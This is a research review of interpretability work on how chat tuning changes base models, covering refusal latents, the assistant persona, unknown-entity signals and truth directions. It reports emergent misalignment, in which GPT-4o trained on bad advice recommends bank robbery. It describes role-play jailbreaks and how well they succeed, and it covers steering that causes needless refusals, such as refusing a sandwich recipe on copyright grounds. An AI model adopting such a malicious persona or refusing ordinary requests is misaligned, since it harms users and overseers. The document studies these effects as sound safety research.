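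Researchers could test the many-triggers account in Gemma 2 2B by amplifying each latent in turn and measuring activation along the single refusal direction at later layers. If that activation rises every time, and its size predicts whether the model refuses, the triggers act through that shared direction. If amplifying a latent produces refusals without raising that activation, the model has a second route to refusal. Suppressing latents would be harder to interpret, since Joad and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that some refusal latents stay inactive until researchers suppress earlier ones.

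### Refusal latents in finished models

A comparison of chat and reasoning models from different developers provides further evidence for triggers tied to a subject. Jiralerspong and Bricken used their crosscoder, which reserves part of the dictionary for each model, to compare Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen3-8B model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning. These models split text into tokens differently, so one may have "1989" as a single token where the other has "198" and "9". The method widens the window of tokens in each model until both windows cover the same text, then takes the activation at the last token of each. This worked for about 99% of the texts in a sample.

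Researchers found a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that is active when an assistant declines to reproduce copyrighted text, especially song lyrics. They had not known about this difference between the models beforehand. Amplifying the latent made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. When the model was asked about photosynthesis, its reasoning raised the possibility that an explanation might be copyrighted, but it then gave one. Suppressing the latent made the model try to supply the protected text, but the text was mostly made up, so the latent controls whether the model refuses and not what it has memorized.

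The latent for Communist Party rhetoric in Qwen3-8B, described earlier, is partly a refusal latent too.

Jiralerspong and Bricken checked these latents in two main ways. First, they tested whether a latent's effect carries over to the other model. They trained a linear map between the two models' activations, without using the crosscoder, and used it to translate the latent's direction. They then steered both models on open prompts such as "What's on your mind?" and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, and both latents scored the maximum of 5. Second, they steered each latent at a range of strengths on sets of 30 prompts about its subject, and Claude rated the replies. The effect was strong in the latent's own model and almost absent in the other. They also tested the copyright latent on 30 harmless prompts and found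 that amplifying it causes needless refusals.

The steering results are good evidence that the latents affect the models' behavior. The exclusivity score is less convincing as evidence that only one model has a concept. A random sample of latents with the maximum score includes one for hiking trails in Llama and one for leap years in Qwen, and surely both models have both concepts. A high score means that a linear map could not carry the direction from one model to the other, which can happen when both models have a concept but represent it differently. Jiralerspong and Bricken also make this distinction.

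Many safety latents appeared twice, once in each model's reserved part, which was meant to hold latents exclusive to that model. These included latents for hacking, sexual content, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety rules, although both models refused such requests in similar ways. Many of these latents are probably false positives. If two models can have separate latents for the same concept, finding a refusal latent that is exclusive to one model is weak evidence that they behave differently.

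This comparison also can't show what chat tuning added, because it doesn't include a model from before the tuning. A latent in GPT-OSS-20B could come from base training, later training or an accident of the data, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about which. In preliminary trials on base models and their tuned versions, their method produced mirrored pairs of latents, much like the twins in the Gemma crosscoder.

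### Base models that refuse

Asking a base model for something harmful is a more direct test of whether refusal was there before chat tuning. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and their chat versions, and counted replies that opened with phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not just refusing at random.

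In two of the pairs, Gemma 2 9B and the small Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base and chat models also seem to use the same internal mechanism, so chat tuning seems to have changed when they use it. Adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base model raised its refusal rate for harmful requests above 88% and made it refuse harmless requests as well. The base model's own direction had a similar effect. Suppressing the direction almost eliminated the base models' refusals.

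One objection is that these were not pure base models. Their developers trained them after the release of ChatGPT, whose refusals had already spread across the web. According to comments under the post, Google also filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's training data, and the data for the next generation of Qwen models included instructions and text written by earlier Qwen models. If so, base training may have included a little chat tuning.

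The third model, Meta's LLaMA 1 7B, offers a partial answer because its web data predates ChatGPT and it still refused about half the harmful requests. But its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, wrote long moral explanations. Steering the base model often produced what *Base LLMs refuse too* calls "incompetent refusal", in which the model says it does not understand or cannot help. Suppressing the refusal direction also failed to stop the base model from refusing. Chat tuning may have changed more in this model than in the other two, although LLaMA 1 is also less capable, which could explain some of the difference.

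The prompt also strongly affects how often a base model refuses. In a follow-up test, Pythia 12B, an older open base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt used a plain user-and-assistant format. It refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, though many of these refusals were the incompetent kind. One commenter points out that a text predictor would write an assistant with more scruples than a henchman. On this view, base models can refuse because they have learned what sort of character refuses. The exact rates mean little because small changes to the prompt shift them, but these results make it hard to argue that chat tuning created refusal from nothing.

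The five latents that Gemma 2 2B seems to have gained still need explaining. Most likely, the general tendency to refuse existed before chat tuning, and tuning added some new triggers for it. This fits the suggestion by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues that tuning revises existing concepts. However, the evidence comes from different models, since the crosscoder study used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and the study of base refusals used the 9-billion-parameter one.

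The chat format could also make triggers that the base model already had look new. Gemma's official format often breaks the base model, so a trigger that works well on ordinary text might not show up in the conversations used for the crosscoder. Latent scaling would then count it as missing from the base model. Repeating latent scaling on harmful requests in a format the base model can follow would show how many of the five latents are really new.

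## What did chat tuning add about the assistant's own character?

Chat tuning gives a model a default character, an AI assistant that has a name and a maker and answers questions about itself. Much of this character seems to come from the helpful people in the base model's training text. Tuning appears to have made the character an AI, given it a specific identity, and perhaps added an internal signal for questions about itself.

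### Questions addressed to the model

Latent 2138, one of the chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B, responds to questions about personal experiences, emotions and preferences, most strongly when they concern Gemma itself. Its activation reached 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and 15.7 on "When are people scared?" A latent for fear would have responded about equally to both, so the gap suggests that this one detects questions about the model.

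The two questions also differ in that the first is about a particular past occasion and the second is about people in general. "When was Napoleon scared?" would be a better comparison.

The latent responds to the question, so the contrast isn't evidence that Gemma has ever been scared. A model that always denied having feelings would need to recognise such questions just as much as one that made up a childhood memory. Minder and colleagues give steering examples only for refusal latents, so it isn't clear whether latent 2138 affects the answer.

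Latent 2138 also isn't clearly new. Its error ratio is about zero, but its reconstruction ratio is 0.43, close to the limit of 0.5, and only three of the 134 chat-only latents have a higher one. The base model probably had part of this concept already. The L1 crosscoder has a similar latent, 68066, for questions about Gemma and requests for its opinions, with a lower reconstruction ratio of 0.28. However, 72% of its activations are on template tokens, compared with 27.5% for 2138. The base model never learned to use those tokens, so the lower ratio may partly reflect the chat format.

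### A chatbot before it is Gemma

An informal experiment in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* suggests that the assistant's role and its name depend on different parts of the model. Dumas, Minder and Nanda took the Gemma 2 2B base model and gradually replaced its layers with those of the chat version. Early on, the hybrid answered "Who trained you?" with "ChatGPT by OpenAI". Once half the layers were replaced, it had begun to follow instructions, though it was still as direct as the base model. It identified itself as Gemma, trained by Google, only after layers 20 to 25, near the end of the model's 26 layers.

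They tentatively suggest that the early chat layers represent the speaker as a chatbot, and the remaining base layers turn "chatbot" into ChatGPT, the most likely chatbot given the base model's training data. If so, chat tuning taught the model a general role in its earlier layers and a specific identity in its later ones. Latent 2138 would fit this explanation because it comes from layer 13, so the model could represent that a question is about itself before later layers supply the name.

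This is a footnote to a blog post about one small model, with no count of how often each answer came up. It also lacks two useful controls. One is to test the untouched base model in the same chat format. If it gives the same answer, the early chat layers aren't needed to explain it. The other is to replace only the last few layers, which would show whether they can supply the name on their own.

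### Dialogue latents found only in the base model

*Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* suggests that chat tuning may need to "delete" and replace outdated representations of how users and assistants interact. In Gemma 2 2B, the post describes a base-only latent, 12698, that seems to become active when an assistant starts responding to an instruction. A chat-only latent, 2325, is active at nearly the same place, at the end of the instruction and often just before the reply. The crosscoder that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet also had a base-only latent for dialogues between a human and a smartphone assistant.

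The evidence for this is thin. Both teams picked their examples by hand and used the error-prone L1 penalty. Minder and colleagues found 1,437 base-only latents in Gemma with L1, but only 5 with BatchTopK.

A latent found only in the base model could mean that tuning made a concept active on every token rather than deleting it, since the crosscoder can miss concepts that are always active. A chat model that always represented itself as the assistant could therefore look as if it had lost that concept.

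Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found similar sets of chatbot latents in their base and tuned models, which also suggests that tuning revised the assistant's character more than it replaced it. Too many chat transcripts in the crosscoder's training data might have explained the similarity, but removing the transcripts cut the number of latents exclusive to one model by only about 20% and left the numbers balanced between the two models.

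### Villains from the training text

Some of the best evidence about where characters come from is from chat models that lose their usual character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. The model then gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. When the model trained on bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

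To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on text from GPT-4o's base training. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after the bad-advice training, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly without making more than 10% of replies incoherent. Adding these latents to the original GPT-4o made it malicious, and subtracting them from the misaligned models made those models less misaligned.

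Wang and colleagues call the strongest of the ten the "toxic persona" latent. In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responds strongly to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that tell the model to play a character. Several others relate to sarcasm, including one for long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

One proposed explanation is that base training teaches a model many characters, some of them nasty. Making a nasty character more likely is an easy way for the model to fit examples of bad car advice, but it also makes that character's other habits more likely.

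Reinforcement learning experiments provide some support for this. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for bad answers, so it had a score to improve but no malicious text to copy. It became broadly misaligned too, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy persona". Misalignment was also easy to undo in a version of GPT-4o that had been trained on insecure code. Only 35 steps of training on correct health advice brought its misalignment score down to 0.5%. Such quick changes make more sense if the model already had both characters.

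But Wang and colleagues did not test whether the toxic persona controls the base model's behaviour. Their SAE also learned its concepts from base training text, so it would tend to represent any change in terms of those concepts, even if later training had added new ones. And they started from a finished chat model, so their results are better evidence of how the assistant gives way to another character than of how it arose.

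Dumas, Minder and Nanda tried a similar analysis on ordinary chat tuning, looking for latents in a base-model SAE that were more active in Gemma's chat version. They found nothing interpretable. They suggest possible reasons, including interference from template tokens, a weak SAE, and a difference between the two models too large for the method. If the difference was too large, that would count against the idea that chat tuning only strengthens or weakens existing concepts.

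Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked more directly for the origin of such characters. In four open models, misalignment training amplified latents for jailbreak characters, sarcasm and deception, and suppressed latents for the assistant's identity. The suppression fits the title of OpenAI's follow-up to the GPT-4o study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*. Steering an aligned model with a single latent made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. Vetter and colleagues then traced these latents to one million web documents from an open training corpus, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. A match between a latent and a story doesn't prove that the story created the latent. Proving that would require retraining the model without such stories.

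Researchers usually find the villain persona's direction by looking at a model that is already misaligned, so the persona could be a by-product of the bad training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this problem by extracting the persona directions before any misaligned model exists and comparing their effects with those of an equal number of random directions.

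### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied the assistant itself, in chat versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, including consultants, bards and ghosts. Each role came with five different instructions and 240 questions, which made 1,200 answers. A second model judged whether the answers fitted the role, and Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer activations over those that did. They did the same for answers the model gave as itself, and defined

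assistant axis = (average for the default assistant) − (average over all fully played roles)

They also computed the direction along which the roles varied most. It ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The roles' positions along it were similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant was about 3% of the range from the consultant end. The cosine between this direction and the assistant axis was above 0.71.

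Part of this may come from the set-up. Chat models wrote all the answers, and in some answers the model played a role while still calling itself an AI. The main direction may therefore partly measure how far the model had dropped its usual character. If so, the default assistant would be near one end almost by construction.

Lu and colleagues ran two tests on base models. In the first, they fed answers from Gemma's chat version to its base version and recomputed the role directions. The main directions were nearly identical in the two versions, which suggests that the base model already told these characters apart. But both versions processed the same text, and any good text predictor should pick up on the different words that a pirate and a consultant use.

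The second test is stronger because it changes what a base model writes. Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with the assistant axis from their chat versions. They gave the base models openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 continuations of each at every steering strength. When the models were steered towards the assistant, more of the speakers in the continuations were therapists and consultants, and fewer had a religious purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful.

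The direction therefore already promoted helpfulness before chat tuning, but the helpful characters were human. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant mostly inherits from these characters and that associations such as being an AI come later. Chat tuning probably didn't introduce the concept of an AI chatbot either, since the Gemma hybrid called itself ChatGPT. Tuning may have linked that concept to helpfulness, so that the helpful speaker is now also an AI. This is hard to judge from the openings, though, because nearly everyone who writes "My job is to" on the web is a person.

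Steering the chat models away from the assistant character weakened their identity as AIs. Qwen, playing an economist, normally named Alibaba when asked where it came from. After steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

Chat models also move along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message predicted much of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77).

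This drift matters for safety. Jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful character succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, while the same harmful questions without the character got harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. Lu and colleagues then raised the activation along the axis to about the assistant's typical level whenever it fell lower. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of ability. They describe chat models as only "loosely" tethered to the assistant, as one would expect if the other characters remain available after tuning.

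### Selected or built?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that models learn to simulate many characters in base training, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the assistant. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a plainer account of the same idea, describes the assistant before this later training as "pure roleplay" and says the basic picture stays true afterwards.

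Chat tuning seems to have built the assistant's character partly from material already in the base model, though whether that counts as refining depends on how the term is defined. Lu and colleagues describe the assistant as an amalgamation of many archetypes, and combining a therapist, a consultant and a chatbot into one speaker is a kind of building rather than just selecting an existing character. But tuning doesn't seem to have started from nothing, because the assistant axis produced helpful professionals even in a base model.

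The most plausible account is that tuning selected a general helper and then built that helper's description of itself. The evidence for selection is better because it includes interventions on real base models. The evidence for building is mainly one borderline latent, a footnote about swapped layers, and continuations that favoured human speakers and lacked AI ones. *The persona selection model* also leaves open how fully selection explains an assistant's behaviour, and how this depends on the model's size and training.

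Emergent misalignment may also be more than a switch of characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful training damages a model's general ability to keep its characters distinct. It proposes repeating the harmful training with an added objective that preserves the base model's questionnaire answers in different characters. If the assistant still turned malicious while the other characters stayed intact, a switch of characters would be enough to explain the change.

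The hybrid's answer suggests that Gemma 2's training text included a lot about ChatGPT, so the character that tuning selected may come partly from the chat tuning of earlier models. Even a clear case of selection, then, would not mean that the assistant comes only from human characters.

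## What did chat tuning add about false claims and missing knowledge?

A chat model should not simply answer even a harmless request if the user has said something false, wants a fact the model lacks, or has left out a necessary detail. Base models already have signals for whether a statement is true and whether a name is familiar. Chat tuning seems mainly to have linked these signals to replies such as "I don't have that information". There is good evidence of this for unfamiliar names, weaker evidence for false claims, and almost none for missing details.

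### Wrong, unknown or incomplete

Minder and colleagues found chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B for three situations that call for different replies. If a user says that Rome is in Spain, the model should correct the mistake. If the user asks for today's weather, it should admit that it has no access to that information. If the user writes only "Translate this sentence", it should ask which sentence.

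| Latent | What it responds to | Reconstruction ratio | Share of activations on template tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14350 | False information in the user's message | 0.33 | 16% |
| 62019 | False information in the user's message | 0.22 | 48% |
| 6583 | Requests for information the model has no access to | 0.25 | 39% |
| 58070 | Requests with missing details | 0.38 | 25% |

All four have error ratios near zero and reconstruction ratios below 0.5, so they count as chat-specific. Latents 62019, 58070 and 6583 also have the three highest values of Δ among the 134 chat-only latents, so they are leading candidates for concepts that tuning added. But 58070 has the tenth-highest reconstruction ratio of the 134 and 14350 has the twentieth-highest, so the base model may well have had parts of both concepts. Latent 62019 has a lower reconstruction ratio than either, though this may be partly because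 it often activates on template tokens.

In the example prompts, latent 6583's activation reached 46.4 on "How did the Giants play in the MLB yesterday?" and was zero on "Who are the Giants?" It reached 52.4 on "What is the current Gold price?" and was zero on "What determines the current Gold price?" Both gold questions contain "current Gold price", so the latent isn't just responding to the subject or to the word "current".

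But both questions that activated this latent ask for recent news, so it may respond only to requests for live data and not to other gaps in the model's knowledge. Asking for the user's own middle name would help test this, because the model doesn't know that either and it isn't news. The L1 crosscoder has a similar latent, 57717, which Minder and colleagues describe more broadly as covering requests beyond the model's knowledge or capabilities. About 93% of latent 57717's activations are on template tokens.

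None of the four prompts for latent 6583 contains a false claim or leaves out a detail, so they can't show whether it distinguishes the three situations. Running all four latents on all three kinds of request would show this, as the shared prompts did for the refusal latents. Joad and colleagues' direction for incomplete requests produced confused replies, which is some reason to expect a separation.

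### What a "false information" latent might detect

To interpret a latent, Minder and colleagues read passages from five ranges of its activation, from barely active to near its maximum. They guessed what the passages had in common, then wrote new prompts to confirm or refine the guess. Including weaker activations is useful because a latent's strongest examples can make it look much more consistent than it is.

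Even so, an obviously false test sentence usually has several properties at once. It is untrue, it is an unlikely thing for anyone to write, and it invites a correction. A latent for any of the three would be active on it. Prompts like these would separate them:

| User's message | If it detects falsehood | If it detects implausibility | If it is a cue to correct the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oxford University is older than the Aztec Empire." (true, but sounds wrong) | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
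| "Sydney is the capital of Australia." (false, but sounds right) | Active | Inactive | Active |
| "Translate into French: The Moon is made of cheese." | Active | Active | Inactive |

Minder and colleagues don't report either latent's accuracy on matched prompts of this kind. They also don't report steering with either one, so we don't know whether amplifying 14350 would make Gemma dispute a true statement, or whether suppressing it would make the model accept a false one. At best, a latent can detect that a statement conflicts with what the model has learned, and a model with 2 billion parameters has learned many false things.

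The two latents may have different functions. Latent 14350 is active mostly on the user's words, where we would expect the model to detect a false statement. Latent 62019 is active much more often on the template tokens, some of which come just before the reply, so it looks more like a cue to correct the user. This is only a guess based on where they activate.

The base model has latents with similar labels. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the latents of published SAEs, lists one at layer 13 of the Gemma 2 2B base model, the same layer as the crosscoder. Its label is "statements or claims that are deemed false or misleading". Another, at layer 9, is labeled as being about false information and misreporting, especially in law and politics. A language model wrote both labels, and they could easily describe latents that respond to news reports about misleading claims rather than latents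 that detect when a claim is false.

### Names the base model recognises

The strongest evidence that a base model already tracks some limits of its knowledge comes from Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?* They had Gemma 2 models complete facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They labelled an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

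They then looked for latents that separated the two groups, using SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on the base models. At the last token of each name, they gave every latent a score:

s = (share of unknown entities where it is active) − (share of known entities where it is active)

A latent that was active on 80% of the unknown entities and 5% of the known ones would score 0.75, the difference between the two. To find a general signal rather than one specific to films, the researchers chose the latent with the highest minimum score across the four entity types. Reversing the subtraction gave them a latent for known entities. In the 2B model, the scores peaked at around layer 9 of 26.

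The "known" latent is active on "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the "unknown" latent is active on the altered titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The "unknown" latent is also active on "Michael Joordan", so it may respond to unfamiliar strings of letters rather than to an estimate of what the model can recall. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" latents were more active and the "known" latents less active, as one would hope.

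Ferrando and colleagues next tested whether these base-model directions affect the chat model. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which it already declined to answer for lack of information. When they added the "unknown" direction, the 2B chat model refused almost all of them. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model made up an answer about Wilson Brown, an invented player it had previously declined to discuss.

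The steering vector was about twice as long as the activation itself, and a push that large can disrupt a model whatever its direction. To control for this, Ferrando and colleagues also steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength. They then edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction. Refusals fell sharply, so the chat model's ordinary refusals depend on this direction. The effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

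This signal is also useful for predicting text. When Gemma completes a fact, some of its attention heads (components that move information between tokens) copy details about the entity to where the answer will appear. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the "unknown" direction lowered their attention even to known names. The signal therefore seems to help control whether the model looks up a fact, and chat tuning could put it to a second use.

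That second use is inconsistent. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given entity, Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and adding the "known" direction strengthened this only slightly. Steering changed refusals greatly, so refusal may depend on the signal much more than the model's explicit statements about its own knowledge do.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs of a coming mistake in the chat version of an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma. They left out the questions it refused and compared latent activations just before its right and wrong answers. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the best latent's activation could be used to identify the wrong one about 73% of the time (chance is 50%). On web text, this latent is active in sentences such as one saying that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". The model answered all these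 questions even though it had some information about its likely errors.

### A default of not answering

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces how such a signal can lead to a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It uses attribution graphs, which estimate how much each latent contributes to other latents and to the next token.

Without the chat format, Claude completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When asked in the chat format which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of him. In the chat format, latents that are active in nearly every conversation with the assistant turn on a group of "can't answer" latents, and latents for unfamiliar names add to the effect. Not answering is therefore the default, and something has to suppress the "can't answer" latents before the model can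 answer.

With Michael Jordan, latents for known entities and known answers do this, and Claude says basketball. To test the mechanism, the researchers amplified the "known answer" latents on the Batkin question, and Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing the same latents on the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified".

Other results fitted less well. Amplifying the "unknown name" latents did not make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, perhaps because the latents that mark him as familiar were still active. The researchers also had to change latents by much more than their natural activations to get interesting effects. They accept that they have found only part of the mechanism.

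The mechanism may also explain some made-up answers. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several "known answer" latents were weakly active, apparently because Claude recognised his name. Suppressing these latents strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. Claude declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

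Recognising a name is therefore different from knowing the answer, and the answer a model has learned may be false. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum reports that Gemma 2 2B places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, and that steering with entity latents still worked on this false answer.

The "can't answer" latents are also active when the assistant corrects or questions the premise of a user's question. So in Claude, false premises and missing information affect the reply partly through the same latents, though the signals that activate those latents may differ. This makes it more plausible that one of Gemma's "false information" latents is a cue to correct the user. But the Transformer Circuits Thread study looked only at a finished model. Removing the chat format from Claude does not undo its tuning, so we can't tell from the pickleball answer what the model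 was like before tuning.

### The direction for truth before and after tuning

A more direct comparison comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They studied base, supervised-only and fully tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, along with a family of Mistral models. Each model saw two true and two false statements with labels, then had to label a new statement, such as one placing a city in a country, as TRUE or FALSE. Du and colleagues took the activation at the last token of the prompt and computed

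truth direction = (average over true statements) − (average over false statements)

The directions from the three Llama versions were very similar. A classifier built from the base model's direction also worked on the fully tuned model. For statements about cities, it was right 95.9% of the time, compared with 94.7% for a classifier built from the tuned model itself. Across six sets of statements, the classifier from the base model ranged from 2.3 points worse to 3.8 points better than the one from the tuned model.

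Du and colleagues then used the directions to flip the model's answers. They measured success by the difference P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), which runs from −1 to 1. For false statements, the score is

(difference after steering − difference before) / (1 − difference before)

For example, if steering moved the difference from −0.8 to 0.7, the change would be 1.5 out of a possible 1.8, a score of about 0.83. In the tuned Llama, the base model's direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90, always within 0.04 of the score for the tuned model's own direction.

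The direction for refusing harmful requests carried over only weakly from the base model. Adding the tuned Llama's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Since directions do not carry over automatically, the other direction's strong transfer is more informative.

Experiments by Du and colleagues suggest that chat tuning kept the base model's representations of facts and added some new ones. They copied activations from a true statement into a false one to see which locations in the model changed its true-or-false judgment. These locations were nearly the same before and after tuning, with correlations of at least 0.98 in Llama. Copying activations from the base model into the tuned one almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed.

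The prompts limit what the truth results can show. They ask for a verdict and give four labelled examples, and the direction is taken from the point where the model is about to write TRUE or FALSE, so it may partly represent the choice between those two words. The results also show that the base model can judge a statement when prompted to, but not whether it does so when a user includes a false claim in a request without asking for a judgement.

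### The signal or the link

The base model already had a signal for unfamiliar names, and chat tuning added some way for that signal to produce a refusal. Ferrando and colleagues found the "unknown" direction with SAEs trained on a base model, and removing it from the chat model stopped many of its refusals. To reduce made-up facts, Google trained Gemma 2 on examples of declining to answer, and this kind of data could build such a link. The Claude study suggests that tuning does something similar for harmful requests, connecting categories of harm that the model learned in base training.

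It is still unclear whether chat tuning created this link or only made the model use it more often. Ferrando and colleagues tested refusals in the chat model but not in the base model. If adding the "unknown" direction made the base model say "I don't know" in a plain user-and-assistant format, the link probably existed before tuning. This is quite possible, since base models can refuse harmful requests.

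Latents classed as chat-specific are consistent with this account, because a new link between old signals can appear as a new latent in a later layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the signal for unfamiliar names is already strong at layer 9, and the crosscoder was applied to layer 13. By that layer, the chat model could have combined this signal with one indicating that a user is asking about the name, producing a direction that the base model does not use. Latent 6583 might be an example, though nobody has traced what activates it.

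The same could be true of false claims, with the base model's truth direction as the old signal and latent 14350 or 62019 as the new combination. One could test this by measuring that direction in the base model on conversations where those latents are active. If it separated true from false user statements there, tuning would have needed to add only the correction. Otherwise, tuning may have taught the model to check claims it wasn't asked to judge. For missing details, there is no comparable base-model signal to test, so latent 58070 could be a new concept, a new combination of old ones, or something the base model represents in a different direction.

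## How much of the change to a chat model do these concepts explain, and are they new?

The latents for refusal, personal questions and false claims explain only part of how chat tuning changed Gemma 2 2B. Even a crosscoder's full dictionary accounts for 59% of the measured difference between the base and chat models over a whole reply, and 78% near the start of the reply. Many of the concepts may also have already been in the base model, with the chat model using them in new places. This is hard to settle because each method for finding new concepts is biased towards one answer.

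### Adding latents to the base model

If the latents capture what chat tuning did, adding them to the base model's activations should make its predictions more like the chat model's. Minder and colleagues tested this on 512 conversations in which Gemma's chat version had written the replies. They ran the base model as far as layer 13 and added the chat directions of a chosen set S of latents:

h_S = h_base + Σ_(j in S) f_j d_j,chat

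They then passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. When S was the whole dictionary, they also subtracted the base model's version of each latent, which replaced the crosscoder's description of the base activation with its description of the chat activation.

To score each attempt, they compared the patched model's predictions for the next token with the chat model's own, using the KL divergence:

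KL = Σ_t p_patched(t) ln(p_patched(t) / p_chat(t))

The sum runs over every possible next token t, and it is zero if the two predictions are the same. Suppose the chat model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, while the unaltered base activations give each 0.5. The KL divergence is then about 0.51. If adding some latents changes the prediction to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls by 91%, to about 0.04, although the probabilities have moved only three quarters of the way to the chat model's values. A large reduction in KL divergence can therefore make the patched model seem closer to the chat model than it is.

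With all the latents, the divergence fell by 59% over full replies and by 78% over the first nine tokens measured (the second to tenth of each reply). The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well. The two models also differ most on these early tokens, where the divergence is more than three times that of the reply as a whole. They probably differ less later because the base model can infer the kind of text from the opening of the reply and continue in the same way.

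The part of the activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct matters too. Minder and colleagues tried the reverse patch, which keeps the base model's version of every latent and adds only the chat model's reconstruction error. Over full replies, this reduced the divergence slightly more than patching in all the latents did. Over the first nine tokens it did much worse. The latents therefore describe how chat tuning changed the start of a reply fairly well, but at least as much of what shapes the rest lies outside the dictionary. (The two reductions add up to more than 100%, so they can't be read as separate shares of the change.)

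Minder and colleagues also tested whether the more chat-specific latents matter more. They took the 3,176 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder with the highest Δ, which measures how much longer a latent's chat direction is than its base direction, and split them into a higher-Δ half and a lower-Δ half. Over the first nine tokens, the higher half reduced the divergence by 50% and the lower half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher half did no better than the lower half. But when they ranked the same L1 latents by latent scaling instead, one half did nearly as well as the best BatchTopK latents. This is good evidence that latent scaling finds latents that matter.

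The 50% figure covers far more than the concepts in the last three sections. The top half contains 1,588 latents, of which just 134 are chat-only. At least 600 have a latent scaling ratio of 0.4 or more, so the base model also has those to a considerable degree. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports a similar test restricted to strongly chat-specific latents. Those from a crosscoder closed only about 10% to 20% of the gap.

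These percentages are hard to convert into a share of everything chat tuning did, for two reasons. First, the starting point already includes the chat model's later layers, so the percentages leave out any change that tuning made there and describe only what passes through layer 13. Second, the test scores one token at a time on text that the chat model wrote. A patched model writing its own reply could go wrong early and never recover.

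### The tokens that mark the turns

About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens. To see how much these few positions matter, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's true activations on the template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. The KL divergence was 0.239 over full replies and 0.507 over the first nine tokens measured. These results were as good as, or slightly better than, those from adding the most chat-specific half of the latents at every position.

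The chat model's later layers can use this patch because attention lets each new token draw on information stored at earlier ones. The last template tokens come after the whole request and just before the reply, so they are a convenient place to store a short description of the request, such as "this is a harmful request" or "the user wants one paragraph". Several chat-only latents seem to represent parts of such a description. Latent 69447 tracks how long a reply the user wants, and latent 10925 responds to requests for a summary. On the same technical passage, latent 10925's activation reached 100.6 when the user asked for a summary and 16.7 when the user asked for a critique. Latent 4622 responds to requests for detailed information, and 93% of its activations are on template tokens.

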